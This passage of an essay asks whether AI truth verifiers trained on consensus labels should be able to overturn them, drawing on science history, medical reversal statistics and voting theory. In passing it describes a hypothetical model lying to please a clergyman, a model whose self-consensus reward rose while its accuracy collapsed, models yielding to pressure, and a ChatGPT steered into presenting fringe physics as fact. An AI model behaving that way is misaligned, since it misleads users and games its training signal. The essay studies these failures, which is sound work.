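# Should an AI truth verifier trained on consensus labels be able to revise the consensus?

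## What a consensus-trained verifier is and what revising the consensus would mean

An AI truth verifier is a model that takes a claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict or a probability that the claim is true. Developers use verifiers to check posts, news stories and the output of other AI systems, and sometimes to supply the reward in those systems' training. Many verifiers learn from examples with labels such as "true" or "false". Often these are consensus labels, which record what a group of people, experts or models accepts about the claim. A verifier trained on them learns the group's mistakes along with its correct judgments.

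In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, three small language models serve as verifiers. Each receives a scientific claim and the five sentences that a search system ranked most relevant to it. Their instructions are to use only those sentences and to answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". The verdict describes how the text bears on the claim, so "Support" can be the right answer for a false claim if the text is mistaken. Other verifiers look for evidence themselves. The one that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built in *DeepFact* (2026) plans its own searches, reads the documents it finds and queries them further before it judges a sentence from a research report.

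### Where the labels come from

Consensus labels can come from crowds. For *AI Powered Fact Verification Analyzing Public Consensus Through Machine Learning*, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pairing of a tweet with a factual claim. The majority's choice went into a column headed "ground truth", and the researchers removed items with no majority. A two-to-one vote could therefore be recorded as fact, and some of the most openly disputed cases were lost.

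Expert labels cost more. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) notes that "gold" labels, the answers a benchmark counts as correct, typically come from expert consensus and extensive quality control. Professional fact-checkers are another source. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real-world claims that 50 organisations had checked. Its annotators agreed on verdicts at a kappa of 0.619, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consensus can enter such data twice, because the fact-checkers may also have reached their verdicts by consensus. At the fact-checking organisation described by Barbera et al. (2024), assessors discuss a statement until they agree and only then publish a verdict.

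Reference works can stand in for labellers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), one language model splits a text into small claims and checks whether the relevant Wikipedia articles support each one. A true claim can therefore count as unsupported if those articles omit it.

The cheapest labels come from models. A developer asks a model the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer as correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewarding agreement can reinforce mistakes that the model's outputs share.

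A consensus label can draw on more than a majority vote. The software in Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* combines the individual annotations with a trained classifier and scores how likely each consensus label is to be correct. Even a careful label fixes one answer at one date. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map the literature on high-temperature superconductivity and found that the consensus differed between families of materials and shifted over time, and its authors could not fully agree among themselves.

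### How training turns labels into a scoring rule

The developer usually starts with a model that already handles language, then shows it labelled claims and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its scores move towards the labels. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) used 16,000 labelled examples and 1,000 rounds of adjustment, which changed all 406 million parameters of each verifier.

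The usual penalty for a claim with the label "true" is −log p, where p is the probability of truth that the verifier gave it; for the label "false" it is −log(1 − p). Suppose the verifier cannot tell a hundred claims apart, and the labellers marked ninety of them true. The average penalty is then −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. That holds whether ninety of the claims were in fact true, or fifty. The score is an estimate of how often labellers accept claims like this one, and it doubles as an estimate of truth only as far as the labellers were tracking the truth. (A model that has learned to report what its human evaluators would judge true, instead of what it has itself inferred, is called a human simulator.)

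Verifiers are commonly tested against consensus labels as well as trained on them. In the standard method, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a verifier's score is the fraction of claims on which its verdict matches the human label. The aim is to measure how often the verdict matches the true answer, but nobody has the true answers. A verifier therefore loses a point when it is right and the label is wrong. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of proposals to hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness, argues that "we can't measure truthfulness, only credibility".

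An anomaly might give a verifier grounds to depart from its labels. An anomaly is an observation or result that conflicts with claims the verifier scores as true, such as a measurement that the accepted theory rules out. A reading from a broken instrument can also look like an anomaly at first.

### Copernicus in 1543

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, describes a hypothetical language model, LatGPT, trained largely on church texts. In 1543 a user asks it, in Latin, whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay gives three possible answers, each with the private reasoning behind it.

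In the dishonest answer, LatGPT reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct, but answers that it is false because the user is a clergyman who will be angry to hear otherwise. In the honest answer that repeats the consensus, it reasons that heliocentrism must be false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so. In the answer that weighs the evidence, it reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope and that heliocentrism fits past observations better, so it answers that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

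The first two answers end with the same words, so a reader who saw only the verifier's verdict could not tell them apart. But they need different remedies. Training for honesty could fix the dishonest model, which already has the better answer, but it would not help the model that sincerely repeats what the Pope says.

Models that give the correct verdict can be just as hard to interpret. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models retreat from established science when a user signals doubt, and found that they did not. But in one model that showed no response to the doubt, the researchers looked for a particular form of internal representation of the user's scepticism and did not find it, so the model may have held steady for reasons that had little to do with weighing the user's stance.

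The consensus of 1543 was more defensible than the invented dialogue suggests. No pope had condemned heliocentrism; Copernicus dedicated his book to Paul III, and the Church did not act against it until 1616. His system did not predict the positions of the planets clearly better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. The phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system could not produce, were not visible until Galileo observed them through his telescope in 1610. A good verifier in 1543 would have hedged, much as LatGPT does in its third answer, and should not have declared the matter settled for Copernicus. The essay acknowledges that a model cannot challenge its own beliefs on every occasion, and that it is hard to say when it should.

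Models similar to LatGPT now exist, but their training texts end at later dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Another model, Talkie, was trained only on texts written before 1931. It predicts that a second world war is unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

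### What "revise" can mean

"Revise" can refer to three powers: giving a claim a score that contradicts its label, changing other claims to keep the whole set consistent, and changing the public record or the next round of labels. There may be good reason to give a verifier one of these powers but not another.

Scoring is the most modest form of revision. LatGPT might give "the Earth goes round the Sun" a probability of 0.4, although every text it learned from treats the claim as false, and nothing else changes. A reader can compare the score with the label and investigate the difference, which is often worth doing. When Huang and colleagues ran their verifier on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, it matched 84.6% of the labels. They then checked the disagreements against the evidence supplied with SciFact and estimated the verifier's real accuracy at 94.7%, since many of the apparent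 errors came from ambiguous claims or from labels that did not fit the evidence. This is the developers' own estimate, but it is plausible that the real accuracy was higher than 84.6%.

Keeping the whole set of claims consistent requires further revisions. If the Earth moves, then it does not stand still at the centre of the universe, and the old explanation that stones fall because they naturally move towards that centre is wrong too. The stars must also be so distant that a sixteenth-century astronomer could not see their positions shift as the Earth travelled round the Sun. A verifier that scores claims one at a time can accept the Earth's motion without revising its scores for these related claims. The essay on truth-seeking measures consistency by how well a separate model can predict one answer from the others, and finds that models which do well on this measure also tend to rank higher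 with human users. But LatGPT's other answers would predict "heliocentrism is false" very well, so a push for consistency can undo a correct exception as easily as it can spread a correction.

Changing the record affects people who never consulted the verifier, and if the record supplies the next labels, it affects the next verifier as well. Huang and colleagues tried a limited form of this power. Specialists with PhD-level training labelled claims from their own fields, including hidden test claims with known answers. They labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Verifiers then challenged the labels they disagreed with and submitted evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After three such rounds, accuracy on the test claims was 90.9%. The gain probably did not come from a second look alone, because the specialists never corrected an error that the verifier shared. Still,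 most of the test claims were sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error, and the verifiers took their evidence from published literature. They corrected the labellers without overturning the literature, which would be a much larger thing to permit.

On Community Notes, the system that attaches corrections and context to posts on X, AI programs have been allowed to propose notes since September 2025. Human contributors' ratings still determine which notes the public sees, through an algorithm that looks for agreement among people who normally disagree. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful in June 2026. This writer can't rate notes, but it influences what gets published by choosing what to propose. It uses models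 trained on past ratings to drop drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept, and it deletes proposed notes that are doing badly. A correct note may therefore never reach raters if the models predict that they will reject it. For collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and contributors help revise, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that a note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

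### Deference or revision

The first argument for deference is that a consensus pools experiments, failed attempts and arguments that no single system has seen, while a verifier works from its training and perhaps a few retrieved pages. Most dissent from the consensus is wrong, so even a verifier with some discernment can lose accuracy by revising it. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the arithmetic for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, h the rate at which a model abandons right answers and b the rate at which it abandons wrong ones. Revision changes accuracy by (1 − a)b − ah, so it helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 90% initial accuracy, the model must reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it reverses right ones. The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that starts from consensus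 labels. When a supposed expert disagreed, all five models in the main test fell short of the threshold and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy; among four newer models in a smaller test, only Claude Opus 4.8 cleared it. The "expert" offered no argument, so these tests measure yielding to pressure more than response to evidence, but a deployed verifier will face plenty of pressure, as well as manipulation. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a customised ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. It then presented fringe physics as fact, in fluent answers that two physicists marked at or near zero out of ten. The method required no retraining, and choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic. Collins and colleagues observe that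 models' answers are ordinarily protected by the dominance of mainstream science in their training text, and a verifier free to overrule the consensus gives up some of that protection.

The case for revision is that a verifier that cannot depart from its labels preserves their errors for as long as it is used. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposed standards under which evaluators would judge whether AI systems state falsehoods. One reader objected that a sixteenth-century society using the same methods would have enforced whatever the majority accepted, and ended up with an AI that recommended leeches for a fever. *Truthful AI* had already conceded that evaluators can be wrong even on supposedly settled questions. It argued that there was a strong case for letting an AI state any unpopular view with suitable caveats, and that many of the evaluators' judgements should stay provisional. Without some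 room for revision, a verifier built in 1543 would still have scored heliocentrism as false in 1610, even with the phases of Venus among its evidence. Errors can also become more entrenched when a system is trained on its own verdicts. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained on the majority vote of its own answers to mathematical questions came to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose, because its answers now matched each other almost perfectly. That is an extreme case, since the training used no outside evidence. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found a milder version in models that read figures. Where the majority answer was wrong to begin with, training on it reinforced the wrong answer, though the size of the effect varied between versions of the data.

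## How often a consensus is wrong and a dissenter right

Tang and Lin's threshold depends on what share of the accepted answers was right to begin with. A verifier can make some mistakes and still meet the threshold if 90% were right, but almost none if 99.9% were. Nobody has measured that share for science as a whole. The evidence consists of some famous cases, which people remember partly because the dissenter won, and counts from medicine, where reviewers return to the same questions every few years.

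### Continental drift, ulcers and quasicrystals

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a geological meeting in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the same freshwater reptile turn up in Brazil and southern Africa, and ancient glaciers left marks in places now in the tropics. Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and they had good objections to Wegener. The forces he proposed, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move a continent. He also measured Greenland as moving west by ten metres a year or more, hundreds of times the true rate. Speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York mostly rejected the idea. Soon afterwards the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the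 hot rock below could carry the continents. That answered the objection about force, but he had no direct evidence and few people changed their minds.

New kinds of data changed geologists' minds about continental drift. Volcanic rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and in the 1950s physicists found that old rocks in Europe and North America pointed to different positions for the magnetic pole. The positions agreed if the Atlantic had once been closed. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews predicted that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the ridge, because the Earth's field reverses from time to time. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 a survey of a ridge in the South Pacific showed almost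 perfectly symmetrical stripes, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move. *The shifting fortunes of drift* (Times Higher Education, 2000) says its writer took this for granted as a student in the early 1980s.

The consensus on ulcers changed faster. Doctors in the 1970s believed that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers, that stress and diet made them worse, and that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Their evidence was that acid-suppressing drugs healed ulcers and that a 1954 study of more than a thousand stomach samples had found no resident bacteria. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, then studied 100 patients and reported in 1984 that all 13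 with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria.

Sceptics could reasonably reply that the bacteria had settled in tissue that was already damaged, and that many carriers never got ulcers. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so his experiment supported the claim that the bacteria cause inflammation but not that they cause ulcers. A trial that he and his colleagues published in 1988 was more informative. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers returned where the bacteria persisted, compared with 21% where treatment had cleared them. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

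In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working in the United States, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam produced sharp spots, which are a sign of order, in a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Textbooks defined a crystal as a unit that repeats at regular intervals, and such an arrangement provably can't have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, much as regular pentagons can't tile a floor without gaps. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry, but Shechtman looked for twins and found none.

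A journal rejected Dan Shechtman's first paper on quasicrystals, and the result did not appear until November 1984. Within weeks two theorists, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, described how atoms could follow an orderly pattern that never repeats. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued until he died in 1994 that the samples were ordinary crystals grown together (twinning), but most crystallographers accepted quasicrystals after researchers grew ones large enough for precise X-ray study, from about 1987. The theorem that rules out fivefold symmetry in repeating crystals still holds, but crystallographers had wrongly assumed that every ordered solid repeats, and hardly anyone had thought that assumption worth testing.

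### Polywater, cold fusion and the denial that HIV causes AIDS

In the 1960s Boris Deryagin, a leading Soviet chemist, reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes became a different liquid, which was thicker than ordinary water and stayed liquid far below 0°C. Laboratories in several countries made it too, and in 1969 an American group published a spectrum that matched no substance they knew and named the liquid polywater. Nobody made more than a tiny amount. In 1970 chemical analyses found sodium and other contaminants, and Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that his own sweat had much the same spectrum. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained his results.

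Cold fusion was a serious possibility for a few months. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than the current could account for. Fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby, but neither man was harmed. Other laboratories reported positive results in the first weeks, though Georgia Tech soon withdrew its own. By early May a group at Caltech had looked carefully for extra heat and neutrons and found neither. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that there was no convincing evidence.

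The third dissent did far more damage. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV does not cause AIDS, and he later blamed recreational drugs and the antiviral drug AZT. He raised some real puzzles, such as why the virus seemed to infect very few of the immune cells it supposedly destroyed, and why years passed between infection and illness. But his theory implied that heavy drug users without HIV should also develop AIDS. In 1993 researchers who had followed groups of men in Vancouver and San Francisco reported that AIDS appeared only in those with HIV, whatever drugs they took. A 1995 British study of people with severe haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products, found that the death rate had risen about tenfold among the infected and stayed level among the uninfected. Duesberg did not change his mind. South Africa's president,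 Thabo Mbeki, listened to the dissenters, and his government delayed treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

### What could have told them apart at the time

Reputation would have been a poor guide to which dissenters were right. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society and Duesberg a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, while Marshall had not finished his training. Conflict with accepted theory would not have distinguished them either, since all six contradicted what most specialists believed. Even replication is less useful than it sounds. Many competent laboratories made polywater because they all used similar tubes, which contaminated the water in similar ways.

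Testing the critics' ordinary explanation gave a better sign of whether the dissenter was right. Critics could attribute quasicrystals to twinning, the ulcer results to bacteria moving into damaged tissue, polywater to contamination, and cold fusion to errors in measuring heat. The explanations for quasicrystals and ulcers failed as measurements improved, while the polywater and cold fusion effects shrank or vanished when tested. A verifier that waited for such tests would have accepted quasicrystals and the bacterial cause of ulcers by about 1988, but never cold fusion.

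A verifier would have done much worse on continental drift. In 1930 the theory had broad circumstantial support, no accepted mechanism and one embarrassing measurement, so it looked much like a failed dissent. No test available then could have settled the question. A good verifier could have given drift a serious probability and taken into account that geologists in the southern hemisphere, who knew the matching rocks firsthand, tended to be more sympathetic. But it would have had no good grounds for scoring the theory as true until the 1950s at the earliest.

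Waiting for complete evidence would not solve the problem. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticises the philosopher Miriam Solomon for setting a standard of proper consensus that arguably no theory has ever met, not even plate tectonics, her own model case. It also notes that people have used dissent as a political tool, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. If a verifier became less sure of a claim whenever the number of dissenters grew, anyone with money could lower its scores by funding dissent.

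### How often medical conclusions change

Six cases chosen for how they ended can't show how often a consensus is wrong. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, offers a better basis for an estimate because it revisits many of its questions as new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) puts the share of Cochrane reviews that change their conclusions at 20 to 30%, citing *Cochrane reviews in perspective* (Hughes, van Wely and Farquhar, 2012) and *When is the evidence conclusive?* (Babić and colleagues, 2022). The second paper is weak support for that figure because it studied how Cochrane had decided to declare 40 reviews stable or closed, and did not estimate how often reviews change.

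Direct counts of how often a review's conclusion changes when it is updated range from 4% to 33%, and much of the spread comes from which reviews were counted. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the reviews available in 1998 with their versions four years later. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) followed reviews from 2010 until June 2017. *The risk of conclusion change in systematic review updates can be estimated* (2019), by the same team, used pairs of reviews and updates to train a program that predicts which conclusions will change. Vladika and colleagues counted changes across questions that Cochrane had reviewed at least twice between 2000 and the start of 2024.

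| Study | What it followed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| French and colleagues | 254 updated reviews, over four years | 23 (9%) |
| Bashir and colleagues, 2018 | 204 updated reviews with a pooled main result | 8 (4%) |
| Bashir and colleagues, 2019 | 63 pairs of reviews and updates | 20 (32%) |
| Vladika and colleagues | 1,535 questions, each reviewed two to nine times | 512 (33%) |

The highest figure covers questions that kept attracting new work, over as long as 24 years, so each conclusion had several chances to change. Another 12,122 reviews in the same collection were never updated. If all their conclusions still held, the share that changed would be under 4%, but nobody has checked them, so that figure is a minimum and probably too low. The 4% in the 2018 study has a similar weakness, since only 77 of the 204 updates had new trials to add.

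A changed conclusion is often not a reversal. Vladika and colleagues sorted verdicts into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and their totals allow a rough separation for the 512 questions that changed. In 237 the earlier verdict was "not enough information", so the later review filled a gap and overturned nothing. In 160 a definite verdict gave way to "not enough information". That leaves 115 that switched between "supported" and "refuted", or 7.5% of the 1,535 questions. A verifier that had scored claims in the first group as uncertain would have made no mistake. In the second group it should have lowered its confidence, and only in the third did it need to change sides. (The questions now form a test for language models called MedChangeQA.)

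French and colleagues' cases are just as mixed. Two investigators judged whether the substance or interpretation of each conclusion had changed, so the changed conclusions include some that became firmer. In one review, a second trial agreed with the first and the reviewers wrote with more confidence. Other conclusions changed because the reviewers had changed the question. Among 119 reviews with new studies and comparable figures, the main result lost statistical significance in five and gained it in six.

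Studies of medical practice give higher rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial found no better than an older or lesser standard of care. Reversals accounted for 13% of the 3,017 trials examined and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. One trial tested the tight stockings that national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Clots formed in 10% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% without them, and the stockings caused more skin problems and other harm.

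The rate was lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals from 2009 to 2018, against 495 trials of established practices, a rate of 13%. The highest rate comes from an earlier review of a single major journal. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that 40% of the journal's articles that re-examined an established practice between 2001 and 2010 found evidence for reversal.

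All these rates probably overstate how often accepted practice is wrong. Researchers run expensive trials on practices they have some reason to doubt, and editors of prominent journals like surprising results. Some of the "established" practices had little evidence to support them; Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list includes fitness trackers for losing weight. A trial can also miss a benefit that exists. The list includes breast screening for women in their forties because a large trial found no significant fall in deaths. The trial's estimate was 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a margin of error from 34% fewer to 4% more. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40, so a verifier trained on the list would have needed correcting on this point. Counting only the 209 of 396 reversals that systematic reviews confirmed lowers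 the rate among trials of established practices to about 13%.

The most useful figures for a verifier show how often claims change given the evidence behind them. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 recommendations that American heart specialists had placed in their strongest class, meaning that doctors "should" follow them. The next version of the guidelines kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and omitted the rest, which is not the same as rejecting them. It kept 90.5% of the recommendations supported by several randomised trials, but 73.7% of those supported only by expert opinion. All of these recommendations had the same official strength, so a consensus label would not have shown this difference.

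### Errors that nobody challenges

Counts of reversals include only the errors that somebody went looking for. The physicist Max Planck suggested one reason people might not look when he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences by comparing the narrow fields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent researchers were still alive.

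After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers were mostly outsiders to the field who did not build on the star's work. Their output in the most-cited 1% of papers rose by about 38%, with no clear rise outside the top quarter. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals.

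This evidence weakens the argument that a claim must be sound because nobody disputes it, since some of the people who would have disputed it may be working on something else. It doesn't prove that the dead scientists were wrong, because citations don't measure truth.

Planck's remark fits great revolutions less well. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept them. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, point out that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did. But in their own study of machine learning, researchers who had succeeded with older methods were slower to switch after AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals in 2012. A verifier could give less weight to agreement among people who have built careers on a claim,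 but it has no good reason to discount people for their age.

### Past failures and the 95% rule

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the history of science should make people doubt current science. The American philosopher Larry Laudan gave the classic argument for doubt in 1981. He argued that scientists now reject many theories that once succeeded at explaining and predicting, such as the theory that heat is a fluid, so success is not the reliable sign of truth that scientists take it to be. Others have drawn the stronger conclusion that today's successful theories will probably be rejected too.

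MIT Technology Review's *Scientific History and the Lessons for Today’s Emerging Ideas* describes the historian Helge Kragh's account of ideas in 1890s physics that had wide support then and have none now. In 1895 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald promoted a physics based on energy that did not need atoms. Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were whirlpools in the ether, a substance that supposedly filled all space. Physicists argued over such proposals at the time, so they are weak examples of an overturned consensus. The ether is a better example, since Kragh writes that physicists debated its nature but hardly questioned its existence.

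In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out a statistical weakness in Laudan's argument. Suppose that early scientists considered 1,000 theories, of which 10 were true, and that every true theory succeeded but only 5% of the false ones did. About 50 false theories would then succeed alongside the 10 true ones, so most successful theories would be false even though success was a good test of truth. If later scientists considered 1,000 theories of which half were true, 500 true theories and 25 false ones would succeed. A long list of past failures is therefore weak evidence about present theories unless we know roughly what share of the candidates were true.

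Kyle Stanford, another American philosopher, applied the argument to the scientists who choose between theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued, mainly from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that they have repeatedly failed to think of the rival that their successors later accepted. This kind of error is hard for a verifier to catch, because the better explanation may also be missing from its training text. But the error may be less common in mature fields, where many more people have had time to search for alternatives, and it affects deep theories much more than plain findings such as the circulation of blood, which no new alternative is likely to overturn.

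Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, advises identifying the claims that will last by looking at the scientific community rather than judging the evidence directly. He considers a claim future-proof if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity". The rule is attractive partly because the alternatives are difficult to apply. For example, *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* argues that a successful prediction shows a hypothesis to be at least partly true, but that only later research can reveal which part was needed for the prediction.

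The rejection of continental drift is not necessarily a counterexample to the rule. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers himself lists the fierce opposition to drift among the views scientists have abandoned. Drift always had some support, especially in the southern hemisphere, so its rejection probably never reached 95% worldwide. Belief in the ether is harder to dismiss as a counterexample, though a defender of the rule could reply that the physicists of 1890 were few and nearly all from Europe and North America.

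These replies are hard to check because nobody polled geologists in 1930 or physicists in 1890, so it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed consensus had fallen short of 95%. Even when none of n independent cases has failed, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If 300 claims had met Vickers's test and then survived serious scrutiny, the true failure rate could still be 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 claims. His rule is still a strong reason to estimate a very low error rate for such claims. A verifier should need extraordinary evidence to score one of them as false, but most claims that verifiers check have far less support.

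### What the error rate does to a verifier's flags

Suppose a verifier screens a million accepted claims, catching 70% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the true ones. That would be impressive, but how much to trust a flag depends on how many of the claims are false.

| | 2% of claims false | 0.1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims flagged | 14,000 | 700 |
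| True claims flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Flags that are right | 59% | 7% |
| Errors left if every flag overturned a claim | 15,800 | 10,290 |

In the first field, overturning every flagged claim would reduce the number of errors by about a fifth. In the second, it would multiply them by ten. If p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the verifier catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). With these error rates, more than half of the flags are right only when more than about 1.4% of the claims are false. This is the same threshold as Tang and Lin's, because s/f, which is 70 here, has to exceed the initial odds that a claim is true.

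The same formula applies to human dissenters. Let s be the chance that a false claim attracts a serious dissenter, and f the chance that a true one does. Famous and unwelcome claims attract many dissenters even when they are true, so f is high and any one dissenter is probably wrong. On a technical question that few people care about, f is lower, so an expert who objects deserves more attention.

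In a sample where 32% of conclusions had changed, Bashir and colleagues' prediction program caught 75% of the changes, and 43% of its warnings were right. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 46% of the conclusions that stayed the same. If it had flagged changed and unchanged conclusions at the same rates in the team's 2018 study of 204 updates, where 4% changed, only about 6% of its warnings would have been right.

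A developer therefore needs to estimate p for each kind of claim before deciding what the verifier may do. The medical studies provide rough estimates, but they miss errors that nobody has found and count some changes that were not corrections of errors. They show most clearly that p varies a great deal within a single field, as it did between heart recommendations based on opinion and those based on several trials. The verifier's error rates will vary too. A figure of 70% is optimistic for a verifier trained on consensus labels, because it has learned to accept the errors it most needs to catch.

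If 2% of claims are false, a person who checks the flags will find a real error in more than half of them, and it may be reasonable to mark flagged claims as disputed during the check. If 0.1% are false, finding each real error takes about 15 checks. Checking can still be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and the checks take little effort, but the flag alone should not change how the claim appears to anyone else. The verifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in about 1,400 true claims, while still catching 70% of the false ones, before it should be allowed to overturn claims at this lower error rate without a check.

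## Collecting labels so that a correct minority is not lost

Some of a verifier's errors start when a developer combines several people's answers into one label. If two of five labellers reject a claim and the developer stores only "true", the verifier can't learn that anyone objected. Sometimes this minority is correct, and the developer has discarded its answer before training begins.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a respectable argument for majority vote, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each voter has the same probability p of being right, and the voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. When p is 0.6, for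 example, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five, about 85% in a group of 25 and about 98% in a group of 101. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and large groups are almost always wrong.

Adding labellers can fail to make the majority more accurate if they don't judge independently. Suppose each labeller copies an influential colleague a fifth of the time and otherwise judges alone, and that everyone's own judgement, including the colleague's, is correct 60% of the time. When the colleague is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. When the colleague is wrong, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority of a million labellers would therefore be right about 60% of the time, no more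 often than the colleague alone.

Labellers can share an error without copying each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that when jurors share the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that this evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. Suppose labellers check claims against an encyclopedia that is wrong about one claim in ten. Each labeller is right 80% of the time when the encyclopedia is right, and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Increasing the number of labellers from five to 101 raises the majority's overall accuracy from 85% to the ceiling of 90%, but lowers its accuracy on the claims that the encyclopedia gets wrong from 6% to almost zero.

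Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two assumptions are in tension, and the encyclopedia example shows how. The labellers are right 74% of the time across all the claims, but their errors are not independent. Their errors are independent if we look only at the claims that the encyclopedia gets wrong, but the labellers are usually wrong about those.

### Weighting labellers by their reliability

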